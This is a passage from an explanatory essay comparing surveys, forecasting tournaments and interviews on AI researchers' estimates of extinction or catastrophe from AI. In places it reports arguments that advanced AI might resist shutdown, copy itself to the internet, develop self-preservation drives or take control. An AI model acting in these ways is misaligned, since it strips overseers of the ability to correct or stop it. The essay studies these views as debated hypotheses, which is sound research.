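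The team also objects to treating AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. Someone can know how to train a language model without knowing how governments, companies and criminals will use it over the next century. O'Donovan and colleagues draw on earlier work in the sociology of technology, which suggests that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than those one step removed. A survey that turns their doubts into a single percentage would hide this, because a 5% entered after long thought looks the same in the results as a 5% entered for want of a better idea.

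Finally, they argue that the public debate already favours extreme promises and threats because so few people are heard. In their first report, quoted by Tech Brew, they wrote that the range of views among researchers was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". An open question lets other researchers decide for themselves what matters.

These are good reasons to also ask open questions, but weaker reasons to ignore the probabilities. AI Impacts published the full spread of its answers, which shows the disagreement that a median hides. Even a poor forecast is some evidence of what the forecaster believes.

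The open question also has its own framing, because it assumes that the respondent is worried and allows only one worry. The word "worries" invites people to think about current problems, which in mid-2024 meant fake videos and chatbots that made things up. Both were in the news, and many of these researchers had seen them for themselves.

### Why the greatest worry does not measure belief

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction this century, and is certain that criminals will use AI for fraud. If the UCL team asked what one thing worries her most, she could honestly answer "misuse by criminals". The team would record this as malicious use, and nothing in the results would show that she also takes extinction seriously. If AI Impacts asked her for a probability, she would just as honestly answer 10%, which would put her in the more worried half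 of its respondents.

A survey that asks a hundred researchers for their greatest worry could find that 0% name existential risk, even if every one of them gives it a 10% chance. Similarly, most homeowners would probably name the mortgage or the roof as their greatest worry about the house, yet they insure it against fire.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an essay by a member of the UCL team, answers its own question in the headline with "Our survey suggests not". That is misleading, because the survey suggests only that existential risk is seldom researchers' *main* concern. The text of the essay acknowledges that the 3% does not tell the full story, since a larger group worries about control or alignment. It also notes that the share was similar in academia and industry.

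A serious counterargument is that researchers may have given many of these probabilities without much conviction. A 10% chance that eight billion people die amounts to 800 million deaths on average, far more than any plausible amount of fraud would cause. If our researcher really believed her number, extinction should presumably be her greatest worry by a wide margin. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 47% of those who saw the main direct question gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment. If UCL's respondents held the same views, at least 39 in every 100 would have given a probability that high and then named some other worry, even if the 47% included everyone in the 8% concerned about loss of control.

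Some of them probably were. But people rarely worry according to this arithmetic. They worry more about harms that are close, vivid and partly in their power to prevent, and a computer scientist who works on detecting fake images has a professional reason to name misinformation. Some may also expect permanent disempowerment to be less terrible than extinction, and the AI Impacts question covered both. The best evidence that the two attitudes can coexist comes from AI Impacts' own respondents, who ranked their worries in roughly the same way. They were more concerned about false information than about a powerful AI with the wrong goals, yet their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%.

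Asking about each risk separately avoids the problem, since a person can then rate both fraud and catastrophe as serious. A team from MIT and the University of Queensland did this with 272 experts, who answered anonymously over three rounds (the Delphi method). According to MIT Sloan, the experts' estimates for catastrophic risks from AI were far above the levels that safety standards normally allow. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that they were also concerned about misinformation, overreliance on AI, and scams. These results show that experts can worry about everyday harms and catastrophe at the same time, but they can't confirm the AI Impacts medians, because "catastrophic" covers much more than extinction.

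In UCL's survey, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks greater. Among the British public, the figures were 57% and 28% in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Researchers therefore come across as relaxed when they talk to the public. But many of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey also saw a real chance of disaster, so researchers' favourable view of AI overall is weak evidence of what they think about the worst case.

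### Other surveys of researchers' attitudes

Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists about the technology's risks and benefits to society, with a response rate of 8%. They found the scientists through a database of journal articles and wrote only to each article's corresponding author. They then used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, and compared the scientists with members of the public. O’Donovan and colleagues, who consider this survey more robust than most, summarise the result:

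| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits. People who dismiss the risks would presumably be in the positive or indifferent groups, which together make up about 21% of the scientists and 7.5% of the public. Scientists were nearly three times as likely as the public to be in these two least worried groups, but about four in five were not. The survey asked about effects on society in general, so we can't tell from it what anyone thought about extinction, and a scientist who saw high risks might have been thinking of unemployment.

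Another survey bears on one step of the extinction argument. Its 475 respondents belonged to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose fellows Etzioni had asked about superintelligence in 2016. According to O’Donovan and colleagues, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That answer concerns only one route to AGI, though sceptics can again quote it as a sign that experts are not worried. A member who thinks that today's methods will stall may expect somebody to invent better ones, and so could expect AGI to come later or to come suddenly. The 51% of UCL respondents who called AGI inevitable were not asked how it would come about, so the two results are compatible. Both surveys predate most of the progress of 2026, which may have changed some minds about scaling.

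In 2025, the Pew Research Center compared the views of 1,013 people it classed as AI experts with those of the American public. As in the UCL survey, the experts were more optimistic about AI's effects, but both groups wanted more regulation.

### What researchers want done

Questions about policy can also show whether researchers take a danger seriously, and they don't require a forecast. When members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence were asked to choose between two priorities, 77% preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% preferred pursuing AGI directly. The size of the majority is limited evidence of concern, because few people would vote against a balance described as "acceptable". Still, most of these members would not put AGI first, although it is the stated aim of the companies that lead the field.

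In the UCL survey, two thirds of researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. A majority thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities. Researchers could hold either view without believing that AI might cause human extinction, and the open answers suggest that many were thinking about profit, bias and the concentration of power.

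One of UCL's results fits better with the view that few researchers expect a catastrophe. Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, which generally means that anyone can download and modify them. Nobody can recall a model after its release, so researchers who feared losing control of the next one would have a strong reason to object. But the team did not define "open source" or say how advanced the models would be, and some respondents may have seen openness as a safeguard against a few companies controlling everything. Researchers at companies were also more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

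The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed foreign policy experts in 2026 about the world in 2035, and Brandt and Segal report the results in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*. Only 5% of respondents expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and more than 70% thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. Their main concerns included disruption of the labour market, democratic backsliding, and AI companies gaining power over the governments meant to oversee them. These experts know about states and treaties, not about training models, so their silence on extinction isn't evidence of what AI researchers think. Their pessimism about governance still matters, because many researchers who are calm about AI may be counting on governments to step in if it becomes dangerous, and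 most of these specialists don't expect governments to be ready.

On 7 November 2026, Sandle reported in Digital Journal, a Canadian news site, that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Sandle presents this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners, and the article's headline refers to self-improving systems and catastrophic risk. This is the most striking policy result, but also the least well documented. Searches have not turned up the survey, and it is not known who ran it, how many researchers answered, how they were chosen, what they were asked or what the response rate was.

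Each of those details could change what the result means. If 45% of researchers want development to go somewhat slower and 10% want it to stop, then 55% favour "slowing or stopping", though most of that 55% would keep building. More researchers would probably support slowing down if every country did the same than if one country did so alone. And we would learn much less from a survey sent to signatories of an open letter than from one sent to authors at the main conferences.

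In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers were divided over whether AI progress should speed up or slow down, as Gizmodo reported at the time. If the 2026 survey asked similar people a similar question, opinion has moved towards caution in three years. That would not be surprising after so much progress in AI, but a different sample or a differently worded question could also explain the result.

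## Forecasts from panels of experts, superforecasters and AI safety specialists

A forecasting panel makes changes in opinion easier to interpret, because its organisers can ask the same members the same question again. AI Impacts wrote to thousands of strangers, and those who replied typically spent about 15 minutes on its questions. Panel organisers choose a few hundred people for their knowledge or past accuracy, and ask them for written reasons as well as numbers. They also include questions about both the distant future and the next few years, so they can later check some answers against events. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, but the short-range record gives some idea of how far to trust the people who made it.

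The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. They include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, so more than half of these "AI experts" do not build AI systems or study how they work. That may matter less than it seems, because the four professions differed about as often as would be expected by chance on questions about AI progress in the first three waves. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

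### The newest estimates of an AI catastrophe

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. It surveyed panel members between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in the panel's ninth wave.

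The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that, with no scenario specified, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The medians fell to 0.08% and 1% for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. They rose to 1% and 5% for a rapid scenario, in which AI in 2030 can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

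It is harder to say how likely the members think rapid progress is. In 2025 the average expert predicted that, at the end of 2030, 23% of the panel would say a rapid scenario had come closest to reality and 28% would choose a slow one. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios, but corrected the wording after readers pointed out that a person can be almost certain that 23% of colleagues will pick a given answer.

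A catastrophe on this scale would kill more than 800 million people but could leave over seven billion alive, so it is not the same as extinction. The definition also excludes a future in which AI takes permanent control without killing many people, which AI Impacts counted. The panel's 10% and the AI researchers' median of 5% are therefore estimates for different outcomes, and they don't show that the panel is twice as worried.

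In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, AI experts thought extinction about a quarter as likely as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and superforecasters thought it less than a fifth as likely. If LEAP's experts see a roughly similar ratio, their medians for extinction by 2100 would be around 2% with rapid progress and 0.4% or 0.5% with slow progress. They might answer differently if asked directly.

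The members' written reasons are more useful than their numerical forecasts for telling dismissal from disagreement. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because governments and society would have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster could grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected that smaller disasters would first frighten governments into imposing safeguards. They may be too hopeful, but they have thought about the danger and have a reason to expect that people will contain it.

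If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the panel gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and attributes about two thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share falls to roughly 30%.

The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70%, and the public gave only 35%.

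The same panel is optimistic about AI in general. In the eighth wave, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In the tenth wave, reported in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted that US life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. The experts also see a 10% chance of catastrophe if progress is rapid.

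### The 2022 tournament

The institute's earlier project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of them in AI and the rest in subjects such as nuclear war, biology and climate. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams, and then debated them with people from the other group. They could win prizes for good forecasts and for giving persuasive reasons for them.

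The organisers could not wait until 2100 to award the prizes, so they used *reciprocal scoring* for distant questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. Someone who believed in a 5% chance of extinction, but correctly guessed that the superforecasters' median would be about 0.4%, would score well. The method rewards people for understanding their opponents, which is useful in a debate, but it doesn't measure whether the opponents are right.

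Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The organisers counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. For 2030, the medians were 0.02% (one in 5,000) for AI experts and 0.0001% (one in a million) for superforecasters. Superforecasters readily entered such small numbers, so the "1 in X" problem is probably less serious here than in a survey of the public.

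Individual answers differed far more than the medians. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers from AI experts and superforecasters for 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Some participants did consider the risk negligible, while others thought it one of the more likely outcomes for the century.

They argued mainly about whether even very advanced AI could kill everyone. Doubters said that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would gain little from the effort of hunting them down. They also expected people to defend themselves and to keep AI away from critical systems. Others answered that companies and governments would give AI control of those systems because doing so would be so efficient. They listed several possible weapons, including engineered diseases, and said that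 an attack might need to succeed only once.

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at one in 260, but they still wanted more work on preventing it. When the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters ranked another risk above AI only once. After the tournament, they imagined spending $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing on such risks, and they put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

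Months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the result. As evidence, the researchers note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These believers also overestimated how worried the other participants were. They thought their view was more common than it was, which is the reverse of pluralistic ignorance.

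Participants have also offered more mundane explanations. They said the superforecasters and experts were tired after months of work by the time the two groups met, and that a comment thread is a poor place to settle a complicated disagreement. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters.

The experts who took part were not typical either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament's AI experts gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. Four years later, despite very fast progress in AI, LEAP's broader group of experts gave 2%, using the same threshold of 10% of humanity. Experts may have become less worried, but the difference is more likely due to the change in who took part.

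### Why the two sides disagreed

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how they paired 11 people who were concerned about AI with 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists recommended by people in the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The researchers picked the 22 participants because they disagreed, so their answers do not indicate how common either view is.

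Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups read background material, argued online and by video, and learned to summarise each other's case well. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many of those who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard.

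Participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a demonstration. The concerned group would relax somewhat if years passed without one. But a typical pair of opponents were about 23 percentage points apart, and the researchers expected the answer to even one of the top cruxes to narrow that gap by only about one point.

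The two groups disagreed mostly about what happens after powerful AI arrives. Both thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. When the researchers asked about the chance of extinction or a steep fall in population or well-being over the next thousand years, the median answer was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

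Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. They mainly doubted that change would come so quickly. They started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be difficult, while the concerned participants started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both starting points are defensible, and results on a coding benchmark in 2030 would give little evidence for choosing between them.

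*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the journal version of the study. The METR question and most of the others will have answers in 2030, which should show which group more accurately predicted what AI would be like that year.

### How good the forecasters have been so far

Participants in the 2022 tournament badly underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than AI experts. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, to the actual outcomes for the Olympiad and three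 tests of language models' knowledge, reading and mathematics.

Both groups were far too optimistic about progress in capturing carbon dioxide from the air and in making cheap hydrogen with renewable electricity. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in either group did no better than a rule that extended the current trend.

LEAP's members have made the same mistake about AI. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed, though the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five correct answers.

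A second forecast also soon looked too low. In the wave that began on 20 April 2026, members forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Task length was measured by the time a human expert needs, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

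In a survey that the research group Epoch AI helped to analyse, 421 people forecast what AI would achieve in 2025. Three quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts did not consistently overestimate AI's progress, as we would expect them to if worried people exaggerate. The median was 20 points too low on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on the other four benchmarks it was either close to the result or somewhat too high or too low.

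They also underestimated AI companies' revenue, predicting a combined $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone build biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Their one clear overestimate was of public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to call it the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

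Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress in the 18 months to October 2026 and found the same order. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, but their forecasts were still too slow, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

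There is some reason to think that people who underestimated AI progress also underestimated the risk. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Among LEAP's experts, too, the estimate for a catastrophe is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. By that reasoning, a forecaster who now finds the rapid scenario more likely should be more worried than before.

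But the sceptics of 2023 already expected powerful AI by 2100 and still put the risk near one in a thousand. The tournament's results don't directly support either side. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions about 2024 and 2025 with their estimates of long-run risks up to 2100, and found almost no relation.

Forecasters have learned from their mistakes, at least about AI's importance. In the spring of 2026 the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. Respondents answered on a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had been furthest off, moved about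 twice as far as the experts, and by then the two groups' forecasts were nearly identical.

### AI safety specialists, and how the question changes the answer

The highest estimates come from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, and nine gave at least 70%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median AI researcher's estimate.

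The organisers invite people who lead work on existential risk, so the selection effect is strong. One critic of the survey added that the guest list favoured one cluster of opinion, and that attendees could read essays by its best-known members before answering. An organiser accepted the point about the guest list but thought many people had probably replied before reading the essays. Either way, the 25% is good evidence of this circle's views but hardly any evidence of what AI scientists in general believe.

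The question also did not mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would count. It covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and for some respondents disempowerment made up most of the total. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power. When asked where more effort should go, 43 of the 59 respondents chose the danger that people will use AI to seize power. As a group, they slightly favoured putting less effort into the danger of AI itself taking over.

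The table sets this result beside others. All the figures are medians.

| Who answered | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment, any cause | By 2100 | 25% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 10% |
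| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2030 | 0.02% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | Within 100 years | 5% |

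The tournament's AI experts show most clearly how much the estimate depends on the question, because the same people answered each version. Their estimate falls from 12% to 3% when the outcome changes from the death of a tenth of humanity to the death of nearly all of it, and from 3% to 0.02% when the deadline moves from 2100 to 2030. A reporter could make the same experts look alarmed by quoting only the 12%, or calm by quoting only the 0.02%.

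A lower threshold for catastrophe produces higher estimates. In the Delphi study, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The definition in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP's experts gave a 0.3% chance by the same year to an event that would have to kill several hundred million people.

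Even professional forecasters can overlook these differences. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced new risk forecasts in September 2026, it contrasted its experts' 0.3% and 2% with a 25% chance of human extinction, which it attributed to Dario Amodei. Amodei had given 25% as the chance of things going "really, really badly".

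## Interviews and small studies on why experts disagree

The sceptics and worried specialists who debated AI risk for eight weeks in 2023 still disagreed at the end, though by then they knew each other's arguments well. Few AI researchers have spent that long on the subject. Researchers' scepticism counts against the extinction argument if they have considered and rejected it, but if they have barely encountered it, their scepticism mostly reflects what they happen to have read. Several teams have used interviews and small surveys to find out which is closer to the truth. The samples are too small or too selective to show how common each view is, but the teams recorded people's reasons, which large surveys seldom do.

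### How researchers answered the argument in 2022

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, about nine months before the release of ChatGPT. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, and found the other five through recommendations. In the invitation, Gates offered payment and asked about AI's benefits and risks in general. Gates later told a reader that the invitation did not mention AI safety. Recipients therefore had little reason to accept or refuse because of their opinions about extinction.

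Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes and roughly followed the steps of the extinction argument. Gates first asked whether and when AGI would arrive, giving the example of a system that could do a chief executive's job. The interviewees then judged two claims, each ending with the words "and this is dangerous": that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

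In a June 2022 talk, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, Gates reported that most of the researchers had not thought about what the world would be like in 50 years. They must have worked out many of their answers on the spot. At some point in the conversation, 75% said that AGI would come eventually, but 22% thought it never would, most often because they didn't see the progress so far leading to it. Others said that machines could not reproduce human creativity, that an intelligent machine would need a body, or that scientists would first have to understand the brain.

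Gates replied that evolution had produced human intelligence, and that engineers are often more efficient than evolution. Thirty people said at some point that AGI would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Gates's team checked four of these cases and found that the estimate came later in the conversation, so these researchers apparently changed their minds as they talked. Four of the nine estimated that AGI was more than 200 years away.

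Of the 95 people who responded to the claim about designers' intentions, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 invalid, so at least 18 did both. Those who objected said developers would solve the problem in the normal course of their work, or test systems before releasing them. Some pointed out that humans don't share each other's goals perfectly either. Gates answered that most humans have little power and are fairly similar to one another, and that neither may be true of advanced AI.

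In the June talk, Gates had the impression that interviewees resisted the claim about shutdown more strongly, partly because it implied real danger. The final count was nearly the same, with 55 of 91 calling it valid at some point. The usual objections were that nobody would design a system's objectives that way, and that people would supervise the system or physically stop it. Gates replied that a system able to reason as well as a human would expect this and might copy itself to the internet first. But Gates conceded that no AI system at the time behaved this way, and sympathised with researchers who thought it too early to predict how future systems would fail.

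Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Just over half said that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of it. The question did not cover which way their beliefs had moved. Still, people who had weighed an argument thoroughly and rejected it would probably not say that an hour's conversation about it had affected them for months.

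### Severin Field's survey of 111 experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field turned the objections from 42 of Gates's interviews into nine statements and asked AI experts how far they agreed with each. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also attended. About 10% responded. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and at most about ten were safety researchers.

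The table gives the share of all respondents who agreed with six of the statements, followed by average ratings on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), with 3 as neutral.

| Statement | Agreed | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.35 | 3.71 |
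| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.93 | 1.29 |

Respondents who expected AI to remain a tool without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always switch AI off, a view Field calls "AI as a controllable tool". Those who expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, a view Field calls "AI as an uncontrollable agent". Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, but the analysis only shows which answers tend to go together and does not sort people into two groups.

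Since 77% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least a fifth must have held both views. The academics' averages are close to neutral on most of the statements, which suggests they were divided or undecided more than dismissive.

#### What the experts had heard of

Field also asked how well respondents knew four concepts from AI safety. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) and 63% for instrumental convergence (the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on). And 77% barely knew coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

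The abstract of Field's paper mistakenly says that 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, and other people are likely to repeat the error. That figure is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. At least 37% knew a little about it, and others had heard the name.

Specialists often don't know terms from outside their own area. In the same survey, 43% barely knew empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, though far fewer knew the term for the argument behind that prediction. *My hobby*, a blog post about informal polls, reports that only 63% of 38 people questioned at the NeurIPS conference in 2024 could say what the letters AGI stand for, though the others may well have had opinions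 about machines as capable as humans.

Respondents who knew the safety concepts were slightly more concerned. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was -0.23, where 0 means no relation and -1 a perfect inverse one. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (the square of the correlation). Field exaggerates in the paper's conclusion by calling the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong.

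The largest gap was over whether people can always turn AI off. Only 15% of those who knew the concept of scalable oversight agreed that they can, compared with 41% of the others. But the few safety researchers could account for much of this gap. Suppose 20 respondents knew the concept and three of them (15%) agreed. If seven of the 20 were safety researchers and none of those seven agreed, then three of the other 13 did, or 23%. That is still below 41%, but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance.

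### Does knowledge cause concern?

Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. This is plausible, since a researcher who has always assumed that people could switch off a dangerous system may become more worried after reading why a capable system would try to stop them.

But researchers may become concerned before they learn about alignment. Someone alarmed by a new model has more reason to read about it than a colleague who thinks the danger is imaginary. The safety researchers in Field's study, for example, were probably worried before they learned the vocabulary on the job.

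The concepts may also presuppose the conclusion. Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents that pursue goals, and Field's two groups disagree about whether future AI will be such an agent. People who find the concept useful have therefore already accepted a disputed step. Dietterich objected to the AI Impacts survey on similar grounds. According to Scientific American, he thought many of its questions adopted an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. Field did not ask whether respondents knew the main concepts in sceptics' writings. If respondents who knew those concepts were less concerned, it would suggest that people mostly learn the language of the side they favour.

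Gates's interviews are some evidence that unfamiliarity is not the main cause of scepticism. Only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, but of the roughly 57 who had not, 30 called the claim about designers' intentions valid when Gates explained it. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* concludes that people who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were "weakly but fairly robustly" more sympathetic to the arguments. Expecting AGI mattered more, and was close to a prerequisite for concern. Researchers at higher-ranked universities and those with more influential publications were also more sympathetic. These results don't support the idea that concern is most common among weaker researchers, though Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the possibility that some would appear by chance.

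#### Attempts to change people's minds

In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts to read: an explanation of alignment by Stuart Russell, an older essay about dangerous technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic scenario of rapid AI progress by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the increase was small enough that it could be due to chance.

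Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could have detected only a large effect. Five minutes of reading also can't be expected to teach much. Some sceptics did engage with what they read, though. One complained of an attempt to "extrapolate naively from a graph", which is a reason to reject the version of the argument in that text.

Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, held a longer discussion at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event.

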